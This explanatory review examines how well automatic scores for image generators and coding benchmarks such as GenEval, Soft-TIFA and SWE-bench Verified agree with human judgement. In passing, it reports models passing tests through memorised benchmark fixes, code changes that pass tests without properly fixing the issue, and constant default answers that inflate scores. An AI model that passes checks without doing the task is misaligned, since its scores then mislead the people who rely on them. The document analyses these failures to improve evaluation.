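The prompt "a violinist on a stage" leads to questions about whether there is a violinist, a violin and a stage. People don't normally write "with five fingers on each hand" in a prompt, so no question covers it. A picture of a violinist with seven fingers, flat lighting and a shadow on the wrong side can score 100%.

People care about such things. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, showed pairs of pictures from 14 image generators to more than 40 AI researchers. The raters compared each pair on overall quality and on six separate attributes:

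- aesthetic quality
- artefacts, meaning visible glitches from the generation process
- anatomy
- composition, such as whether objects are in the right places
- style
- object adherence, meaning whether the requested objects are there

The overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, the one that question-based scores measure most directly. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to people. Another possibility is that both pictures in a pair usually contained the requested objects, so raters had to choose on other grounds. People would presumably still mind if an object they had asked for were missing.

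GPT-4o, the best general model in the study, agreed most closely with people on object adherence, the aspect their overall ratings depended on least. Its ratings had a Pearson correlation with the human ratings of 0.50 for object adherence, but only 0.35 for artefacts and 0.34 for style.

In a separate experiment, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested whether models could recognise impossible bodies. They used a 3D model of the human body and gave half of the figures joint positions that no real body could have. Since a program set the joints, the correct answers were certain. These are the results for anatomy and for a second task, judging whether an object was in the stated direction from another:

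| Reader | Anatomy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.2% | 99% |
| Best model with special training | 57.6% | 91.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% |

Guessing would give about 50% on anatomy, so the general models could barely tell real bodies from impossible ones. They often rejected normal but energetic poses, such as kicking a ball. When the models estimated the joint angles first, the angles were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. Special training helped a great deal with direction but only a little with anatomy.

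These models date from 2024, so the results don't show what current models can do. The test also used plain 3D figures with badly bent joints rather than generated pictures with extra fingers or melted faces. People missed some of the defects too.

One remedy is to ask a few fixed questions about every picture, such as whether the hands are well formed and whether the shadows match the light. This works only if the model answering the questions can see the defects. Benchmark makers could test that beforehand with pictures they have deliberately damaged. The 3D figures made this easy to do for anatomy. Benchmark makers should also word some questions so that a good picture gets a "no", because a model that tends to say yes would otherwise approve bad pictures too.

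For now, separate human ratings of visual quality are the safest check, but the raters need to be told to judge quality specifically. When Liu and colleagues compared UmniBench scores with human opinion, they had volunteers rate how well each picture matched its prompt. Those ratings can support UmniBench as a measure of prompt alignment, but they give little information about whether it misses ugly or malformed pictures.

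### Good pictures that get low marks

A weak reader can give a good picture a low score. When UmniBench compared readers on pictures from the same generator, BLIP-VQA, an older model, gave fewer than half as many right answers in the first stage as Kimi-VL. Most of the details BLIP-VQA got wrong must have been visible.

Current readers are far better but still make mistakes with fine detail. The best model in MMGist, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 75.4% on visual perception. When Yuan and colleagues sorted its errors across the whole benchmark, 22.8% were errors of perception, mostly misread symbols or small details. Raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high increased their average perception score only from 59.2% to 60.7%. These figures understate how well readers do on ordinary pictures, because Yuan and colleagues removed the questions that nearly every model could answer.

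The easiest way to find misreadings is to have a person, or a stronger reader, recheck a sample of the wrong answers. If the picture does show what the prompt asked for, the reader made the error. Rechecking a sample of the right answers would show the opposite error, and the two error rates could then be used to roughly correct the score.

Low marks can also come from an error in an earlier step, because UmniBench's edits build on one another. If each of two edits succeeds 80% of the time and a model can't recover when the first one fails, only 64% of the final pictures will be right.

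In UmniBench's test of image editors, GPT-4o draws the first picture for every editor. Qwen-Image-Edit leads Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by 80.82 to 77.02 after one edit, but trails it by 64.09 to 70.18 after two. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Qwen-Image-Edit is worse at the counterfactual changes in the last stage or whether its first edit leaves more damage in the picture for its second edit to deal with.

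A benchmark could separate earlier mistakes from mistakes in the second edit by running that edit twice, once from the model's own picture and once from a picture that people have checked. The difference in score would measure how much the earlier mistakes lowered the result. Without any new runs, Liu and colleagues could also report the last-stage score for only those cases in which the model answered every earlier question correctly. This is less reliable, because those cases are probably easier than average.

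Edits that the models never made could also help explain why OmniGen2, OneCAT and Lumina-DiMOO tie at 39.96% on UmniBench's fourth question, which asks about a detail that the first edit should have changed, such as a colour or texture. The other five models score between 71.67% and 83.11%. The three tied models are also the weakest on the seventh question, which asks about a detail from the second edit. The seed picture in which OmniGen2 left the word "GROW" unchanged fits this explanation.

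Failure to make the edits would explain why the three scores are low, but not why they are exactly equal. A constant answer explains the tie more easily.

Models do behave like this in other tests. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that some scores hold up when the pictures are removed because the models keep giving an answer that happens to be common in the answer key. The two explanations may also both apply to UmniBench, with models falling back on a default answer when they could find no change in the picture. Both remain guesses. Counting the answers each model gave would show whether the constant-answer explanation is right.

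### Do FID and CLIPScore fill the gap?

Two older automatic scores need no questions at all, so they might seem able to catch what the questions miss. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) relies on an image-recognition network called Inception, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, or features. FID compares the averages of these features, *μ*, and the way they vary together, *Σ*, for real (*r*) and generated (*g*) pictures:

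$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula becomes the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real pictures, and 6 and 1 in the generated ones, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

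Unlike question-based scores, FID is broadly sensitive to realism. But it is calculated over a whole set of pictures, so it cannot pick out the violinist with seven fingers. It also doesn't use the prompts, so shuffling the pictures among them would leave FID unchanged, even though almost every picture would then have the wrong prompt.

CLIPScore does use the prompt. It depends on the angle between CLIP's lists of numbers for the picture and the text:

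$$\text{similarity} = \frac{f_I(\text{picture}) \cdot f_T(\text{text})}{\lVert f_I(\text{picture})\rVert \, \lVert f_T(\text{text})\rVert}$$

Models can be hard to tell apart by this similarity score. When Zhang and colleagues used it to compare each model's descriptions with the original pictures, all six models averaged between 0.279 and 0.284 on MMStar.

They also measured how similar the redrawn pictures were to the originals, using CLIP embeddings. On OCR-VQA, where the questions depend on text in the picture, ranking the six models by this similarity gave the same order as ranking them by SGU score. On MMBench the orders differed, and Janus-Pro had the highest similarity but the lowest SGU score. Janus-Pro was also the weakest at answering questions about the original MMBench pictures, so the similarity may be a better guide than the SGU score to how well it draws.

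In the Unison paper, Liu and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 that found significant gaps between these older metrics and human judgement, especially for complex scenes. That work introduced GenEval and two other tests of whether pictures follow detailed prompts. FID ignores the prompt by design, so the work is a stronger argument against CLIPScore than against FID as a measure of realism.

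By 2026, many researchers had moved to question-based tests, models trained on human preferences, and vision-language models as graders. But Zhang and colleagues still describe FID and CLIPScore as typical ways to measure image generation.

Preference models come closest to measuring the general appeal that question-based scores miss. PickScore was trained on pairs of pictures from which people had chosen the better one. In the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.50 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. But PickScore gives only a single number, so a developer can't tell from it whether people would object to the hands, the light or the style.

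Liu and colleagues trained Unison's judge, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 8,000 examples that people had labelled. Training raised its average agreement with people on 231 test samples from 0.770 to 0.887, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.884. But when it grades a picture generated from a caption, it answers questions about the objects, colours, numbers and positions in that caption, so a malformed hand still doesn't lower the score.

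## How closely do these scores follow human judgement?

Question-based scores agree moderately well with human ratings of single pictures, and often quite well with human rankings of models that differ a lot in quality. Agreement is less certain for the best image models, which people now most want to compare. Almost all of the evidence is about prompt alignment, not visual quality.

### Studies by the methods' own designers

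Most of these methods came with a human study. The main ones are:

| Study | Pictures | Raters | What they judged | Agreement with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, TIFA | 800, from 160 prompts and five models | 2 per picture | "Does the image match the text?" (1 to 5) | Spearman 0.49 to 0.60, depending on the reader |
| Lin and colleagues, VQAScore | 3,162, from 527 prompts and six models | 3 per picture | How well the picture matches the description (1 to 5) | Pearson 0.47 |
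| Ghosh and colleagues, GenEval | 1,200, from three sources | 5 per picture | Objects, numbers, colours and positions | Same verdict on 83% |
| Liu and colleagues, UmniBench | Number not given | 24 volunteers in all | How compatible the picture is with the prompt (1 to 5) | Spearman 0.808, Pearson 0.828 per case |

The last column does not rank the methods, because the studies used different pictures and different measures of agreement.

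TIFA's agreement with human judgement depended heavily on the reader. The Spearman correlation was 0.49 with the weakest of five readers and 0.60 with the best, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. When Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the questions, the weakest reader gave the same answer as people 76.1% of the time and the best, mPLUG, 84.5%. More than three quarters of mPLUG's wrong answers came from faults in the picture, and the rest came from mPLUG misreading a good picture.

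Lin and colleagues tested VQAScore on their own set of ratings and five existing ones. On three of the existing sets, its AUROC was 85.3, 77.0 and 85.0 (AUROCs in this section are multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50). On TIFA's pictures, VQAScore put 71.2% of pairs in the same order as people did. In the fifth set, people had chosen between two pictures, and Lin and colleagues selected 100 of these pairs by hand to remove unreliable labels. VQAScore gave the higher score to the picture people chose in 84 of the 100 pairs, and CLIPScore did so in 76.

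The paper that introduced VQAScore also introduced GenAI-Bench, a set of harder prompts from professional designers that involve comparisons, counting and negation. VQAScore ordered only 63.3% of pairs in this set as people did, so agreement on simple prompts may not carry over to complicated ones. VQAScore and the human raters still both ranked DALL-E 3 first on nearly every skill.

For GenEval, raters first listed every object they recognised, then gave the number, colour and position of the objects in the prompt. GenEval's results matched the raters' judgements on 83% of pictures, while pairs of raters agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five raters agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, with a separate pass mark tuned for each task, matched the raters on 80% of all pictures and 87% of those where they all agreed. GenEval's overall lead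 was small, but it was 22 points ahead on counting.

Ghosh and colleagues retrieved a third of the GenEval pictures from LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, instead of generating them. GenEval's detector was trained on photographs, so these pictures may have been easier for it than generated ones.

UmniBench has the highest correlations in the table, and its study is the most relevant to self-scores, because the human check of UniEval used an outside reader. But Liu and colleagues do not say which models made the pictures, how many cases the volunteers rated or how closely the volunteers agreed. If the pictures came from both strong and weak models, much of the correlation could reflect the difference between those models. A high correlation would then not show that the score can be used to tell apart two pictures from the same model.

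SGU, the describe-and-redraw test, has no human study. Zhang and colleagues do not compare SGU scores with anyone's opinion of the redrawn pictures.

### Raters mostly judged prompt alignment

The raters in these studies judged whether a picture matched its prompt. Hu and colleagues told their raters to focus on this and not on image quality. Lin and colleagues state that VQAScore does not currently evaluate aesthetics.

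An image can match its prompt and still be badly formed, as an example from the later GenEval study by Kamath and colleagues shows. Their instructions to annotators include a picture for the prompt "two dogs" in which one dog has two faces. Annotators answered one question about whether the image matched the prompt and another about whether its objects were well formed. For this picture, the instructions give the correct answers as yes to the first and no to the second. Kamath and colleagues included the second question mainly to stop poor quality from influencing answers to the first, and they used only the first in their analysis, so an automatic score that gives the two-faced dog full marks agrees perfectly with their human standard.

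*DynT2I-Eval* is an exception. Its human check used 450 comparisons of two pictures and covered perceptual and aesthetic quality as well as alignment. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.70 between the automatic choices and the human ones. Each case included the automatic evaluator's decision. If the annotators could see that decision, they may have been more likely to agree with it.

### GenEval two years later

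In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues compared GenEval with human judgement again, using newer models. Eight models each made one picture for each of the 553 prompts, and six of them made a second set from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three annotators judged every picture, giving 23,226 annotations, and all three agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

These results are for the original prompts. The human score is the percentage of pictures that most annotators accepted, and the gap is that score minus GenEval's, apparently calculated before rounding.

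| Model | GenEval | People | Gap | Rank on GenEval | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 2 | 3 |
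| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 3 | 1 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human judgements for the two oldest models, but the gap was 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift, and note that papers often announce improvements of only 2 or 3 points on GenEval.

They blame GenEval's fixed detector, which was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Newer image models produce pictures that look less and less like those photographs. In COCO, a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. The detector recognised a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel as a bench. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush as a bird, perhaps because COCO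 has many birds in the sky and few toothbrushes. GenEval's fixed rules also cause mistakes. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much.

Simple arithmetic may explain even more of the gap. If people accept a share *f* of the pictures, and GenEval accepts a share *t* of those and a share *u* of the rest, then

$$\text{gap} = f\,(1-t) - (1-f)\,u$$

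GenEval's detector sometimes accepts wrong pictures and sometimes rejects correct ones. These mistakes can almost cancel out in the score when the image model is weak. A strong model gets nearly all its pictures right, so nearly all the mistakes are wrong rejections. The gap between GenEval's score and human judgement then grows, even if the detector is as accurate as before.

A straight line fitted to the eight pairs of scores gives *t* ≈ 0.85 and *u* ≈ 0.15. With those rates fixed, the gap would be about −2 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 13 for Gemini. GenEval would agree with people on 85% of pictures from any model, close to the 83% that Ghosh and colleagues originally found. So about three quarters of Gemini's gap could have appeared without the detector becoming less accurate. The remaining 4 or 5 points suggest that the detector makes more errors on Gemini's pictures. Eight averages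 are too few to be sure of this split, but measuring agreement on individual pictures for each model would settle it.

### A high correlation with the wrong winner

The ranks in the table can be turned into a Spearman correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Gemini's ranks differ by 2, those of four other models differ by 1, and the rest match, so the squared differences add up to 8. The correlation is 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. The Pearson correlation is even higher, about 0.98.

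By the usual standards that is excellent agreement, but people put Gemini first, and it comes third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. People accepted only about four more pictures from Gemini than from Qwen-Image, which is practically a tie, while Qwen-Image scored 6 points higher on GenEval. Anyone using GenEval to choose the best model would have picked the wrong one, or at least seen a clear lead where there was none. Gemini's 5.4-point lead over Bagel among people is about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

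The correlation is high mainly because the older models are so much worse. Among the four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art (Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini), the correlation is only 0.40. Error rates that are the same for every model can't explain the wrong order, because they would leave the ranking unchanged.

GenEval looks even worse on the longer prompts, where the rank correlation over the six models tested is just 0.09. But people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the pictures from each of the four state-of-the-art models, a spread small enough that chance could produce it, so there is little difference left to rank. Kamath and colleagues conclude that GenEval is saturated, meaning that the best models have almost no room left to improve on it. This was not apparent from the automatic scores for these four models, which ranged from 79.6 to 87.2.

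Three months after the audit, *RAISE* still described GenEval's detectors as having "strong human correlation". In November 2026, *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* reported scores on GenEval, but also on two successors, GenEval 2 and GenEval++.

### GenEval 2 and the age of the reader

Kamath and colleagues collected human judgements on half of GenEval 2, using pictures from the same eight models. In a pilot with 200 items, three annotators agreed completely on 91% of them, so the main study used one annotator per picture.

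With Qwen3-VL as the reader, the geometric-mean version of Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 94.5, compared with 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. The differences are small, and the order depends on the reader. With GPT-4o, VQAScore came first at 91.2, followed by Soft-TIFA at 90.6 and TIFA at 86.6. Changing the reader made about as much difference as changing the method.

Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean ranks the eight models in the same order as people do, and for the four strongest it is within 2 points of the share of elements that annotators ticked. The geometric mean overstates how many pictures are completely right. The gap is largest for Gemini, as it was with the old GenEval. Gemini scores 44.6, but people judged 31.0% of its pictures to be right.

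Kamath and colleagues also tested whether readers go out of date. They compared three versions of the same reader, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, on pictures from each of the eight image models. With VQAScore, each reader's scores matched human judgements well for image models older than the reader, and progressively less well for newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA. Kamath and colleagues suggest that when a kind of picture is unfamiliar, a reader can answer a short question about one element more easily than a question about the whole prompt.

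Part of the decline may occur because newer image models make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any reader to detect, however new it is. Either way, replacing a detector with a general vision-language model does not solve the problem permanently.

### Newer tests

*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested Soft-TIFA on more recent image models and found much weaker agreement. Its prompts describe simple scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and each gives the number of objects and a logical condition, for example that every cube has a sphere behind it. Two of the researchers labelled the objects in 3,887 pictures, and a logic program used the labels to check whether each picture met its condition.

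On prompts with a single condition, Soft-TIFA and a grader that rated the whole picture from 1 to 5 had AUROCs between 80 and 92 for the open models FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. For GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the AUROCs were only 54 to 68, not far above guessing. Abraham and colleagues attribute the gap to the kinds of mistakes the models made. The open models left out objects, deformed them or drew the wrong scene, while the stronger models made small errors such as reversing the positions of two objects.

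This result is a warning, but it doesn't test Soft-TIFA at its best. The reader was GPT-4o, which is older than both of the stronger image models and was the weakest reader for Soft-TIFA in the GenEval 2 study. The prompts also set logical conditions about coloured shapes, which most prompts don't. The good results for the open models are uncertain too, because only about 22 of FLUX.1-dev's 710 pictures and 12 of Qwen-Image's 710 were right.

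Abraham and colleagues' own score uses an object detector, as GenEval does, followed by the logic program. Its AUROC was between 88 and 98 for all four models. It had an advantage because the same logic program produced the human verdicts, so both used identical definitions of "behind" or "left of". The score matched the human verdict on 96.6% of Qwen-Image's pictures, but a program that rejected every picture would have matched 98.3%. The 96.3% agreement for GPT-Image-2 is much stronger evidence that the score works, because 58% of that model's pictures were right.

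*Blending Concepts* (2026) presents another benchmark, which tests visual metaphors, partly with multiple-choice questions. It reports that changing the reader hardly affected the ranking of 11 image models (Spearman correlation 0.991). This shows that the ranking does not depend on one reader's particular errors, but two readers can make the same errors. Five trained annotators therefore also assessed 200 pictures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main reader's ratings differed from theirs by less than 0.8 on average. That is close enough to separate good pictures from bad ones, but not to rank two of similar quality.

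*DefaultShift* (2026) examines which colours and backgrounds image models produce when the prompt does not specify them, and whether faster versions of a model produce different ones. To check the automatic reader that labels these features, three people labelled each of 300 pictures. The automatic reader matched the majority label in 91% of the clear cases for colour and 87% for background. If the unclear cases count as errors, those figures drop to 79% and 71%. There was no sign that the automatic reader was less accurate on pictures from the faster models, but the study was too small to rule this out. For one of the two fast versions, the confidence interval for the loss of accuracy reached 12 percentage points.

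### How reliable are the human ratings?

People don't always agree, even about the main colour of an object. In *DefaultShift*, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.71 for colour and 0.64 for background. Several other studies use Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 also means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.67 for the TIFA ratings and 0.72 for pictures in GenAI-Bench. When people answered TIFA's individual questions instead of rating whole pictures, alpha rose to 0.88.

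Noise in human ratings lowers the correlation that even a perfect automatic score could reach. If alpha (*α*) is taken as a rough measure of how reliable one rater is, the average of *k* raters has reliability *R*, and the highest correlation one could expect is its square root:

$$R = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}, \qquad r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{R}$$

TIFA used two raters, which gives an *R* of about 0.80 and a ceiling of about 0.90. GenAI-Bench used three, and its ceiling is about 0.94. Dividing the reported correlations by these ceilings raises TIFA's best result from 0.60 to about 0.67 and VQAScore's result from 0.47 to about 0.50. So disagreement among raters explains only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

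Averaging more raters does not help if the form of the question itself changes the result. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 annotations to test this. Raters judged pictures from four models in four ways. They rated the whole picture from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt the picture matched, answered yes/no questions of the Davidsonian kind, or chose the better of two pictures. There were two sets of 1,000 prompts, one drawn from existing collections and one written to cover particular skills. These are the average ratings on the first set, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

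| Model | Word by word | Whole picture, 1 to 5 | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is almost level with the best model in the first two columns but clearly last in the third, where Imagen moves up from last to second. Muse was significantly better than Imagen when raters marked words, but significantly worse when they compared the two models' pictures side by side.

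The prompts explain some of this. Raters can't easily judge an image of "a futuristic sculpture", or of a bottle of Irn-Bru if they have never seen one. On the second set, which has more controlled prompts, Muse had the highest average and Stable Diffusion 1.5 the lowest in all three columns. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the 725 prompts from that set on which raters mostly agreed, all four methods ranked the models in the same order. They warn that dropping the disputed prompts may leave an easier test.

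Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was lowest for 1-to-5 ratings of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.36) and highest for word-by-word marks on Muse (0.82). The detailed methods were generally more consistent. Choosing between two pictures was less consistent, with an alpha below 0.5 in half of the comparisons.

Which automatic method did better also depended on the kind of human rating it had to match. On the first set of prompts, PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP, was worse than TIFA at predicting 1-to-5 ratings of single pictures, but it picked the better of two pictures 64.3% of the time, against 41.7% for TIFA.

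TIFA's correlation with human ratings also depends on how the method is implemented. When Wiles and colleagues rebuilt it with other models, using PaLM to write the questions and PaLI to answer them, its correlation with the original human ratings fell from 0.60 to 0.43. Of the three improvements they made to the method, removing questions that had no basis in the prompt helped most on their own prompts. On the first set of those prompts, it raised the correlation with human ratings on a 1-to-5 scale from 0.42 to 0.51.

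### When scores and people agree

Automated scores have agreed best with human judgement on concrete elements that are easy to see. Objects, colours and materials mostly fit this description, but actions, such as one animal chasing another, do not. In the GenEval 2 study, people judged that the four strongest models had drawn 65.0% of the requested actions correctly, but Soft-TIFA's figure was only 31.4%.

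The model that reads the images should be about as recent as the models that generate them. Most of the evidence for this comes from Kamath and colleagues, and the *LogicVal* results are at least consistent with it. A score validated on images from 2023 may still be useful, but the old figure for its agreement with human judgement should not be quoted for a 2026 image model.

Agreement also looks better when quality varies widely, whether across models or prompts. GenEval 2 has prompts with 3 to 10 elements. Across the eight models, people accepted 43% of the pictures for the shortest prompts and 1% for the longest. Based on those figures, a score that ignored the picture and simply preferred shorter prompts would have an AUROC of about 79. Soft-TIFA's 94.5 is well above that, but less impressive than it looks next to the chance level of 50. Comparing pictures made from the same prompt would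 remove this effect.

The raters must also judge what the score measures, which for nearly all of these methods is prompt alignment. Whether they use the same format as the score seems to matter less. In the Gecko study, the automatic Davidsonian score correlated at 0.42 with people's answers to questions of the same kind and at 0.47 with their ratings from 1 to 5.

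## What do automatic checks miss in code and mathematics?

Tests for computer code miss any fault that no test covers, and they also reject some good solutions that differ from the one the test writers expected. In mathematics, comparing final answers misses bad arguments that reach the correct answer. If a program checks every step of a formal proof, there is very little doubt that the proof is correct, but people still have to make sure that the theorem means what they intended.

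### How SWE-bench Verified scores a code change

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects written in the language Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring:

1. The model receives an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, and the project's code from before the fix.
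2. It writes a change to the code without seeing the tests.
3. A program applies the change and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which guards against damage to other features.
4. The change counts as correct only if it passes every test.

The tests come from the project, usually from the people who fixed the issue. They wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to define what any acceptable fix must do. For the 2024 "Verified" version, OpenAI, knowing this could cause trouble, had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and kept 500.

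### Would the projects accept the changes?

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared these scores with the judgement of people who maintain the projects. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the 500 issues. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. In its main comparison, METR counted a change as successful only if it passed the tests and a maintainer would have accepted it.

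Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{share accepted}}{0.68}$$

If the maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get a corrected rate of 50%.

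On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers accepted their changes on about 23% before the correction and about a third after it.

The size of the correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. A 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The corrected gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 points at 81%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since these are already in the projects. That would make the 68% too high and the corrected gap too large.

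Maintainers rejected some changes only for code quality, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes passed every test but did not properly fix the issue, or broke something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable changes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

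When METR also counted every change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the scores were still only about half of the test scores, so small complaints don't explain the whole gap. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences between these gaps could come from the reviewers as much as from the projects.

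The most important caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises the change. Many of the quality problems look easy to fix that way, and METR says it is not claiming that agents can't write acceptable code. Better instructions might also have helped, and the newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now more than a year old. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

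It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, the corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. But when METR kept only the models that led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1 points.

A smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, gives more detail about the faults. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. It passed the original tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff, not the projects' maintainers, then examined 15 of its changes and found none that was ready to use:

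| Fault | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

When a change passed the tests, its main function tended to work, but passing was a poor guide to its other faults. Four changes are too few to be sure of this. METR estimated that each of the four needed about 26 minutes more work. People had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks, so the agent had still done much of the work.

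Both projects are large and have high standards. Someone who wants a short program for their own use may not care about documentation or formatting, so the test score could be a much more accurate measure of whether the code meets their needs.

### Tests that reject good solutions

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in February 2026. It took 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

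- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the code that the issue did not mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One task, from the project pylint, was to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it uses. The tests load a function from the original fix by its name, `get_annotation`, so a model that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another task, from the mathematics package sympy, the model received a description of only one issue, but the tests covered all three that the original change fixed.

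The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 tasks it found faulty make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out 362 tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

METR found far fewer wrong rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a change for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the change, which is a stricter standard than whether the code works. METR also did not look specifically for tasks that a strong model kept failing.

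Strict tests matter more when a benchmark's tasks or solutions have leaked into training data. A model that has memorized the original pylint fix can use the name `get_annotation` and pass, while one that solves the problem from scratch may fail. OpenAI noticed a similar pattern when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

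OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many, so it is hard to say how much memorization raised their scores. If the 82 faulty tasks are impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

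OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

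In some of these tasks, the tests had the reverse fault of checking too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of all tasks, and the figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. In the remaining faulty tasks, roughly 23% to 25% of the benchmark, a good solution could fail. A model that worked only from the task description should therefore score no more than about 77%, yet the best score had reached 80.3%.

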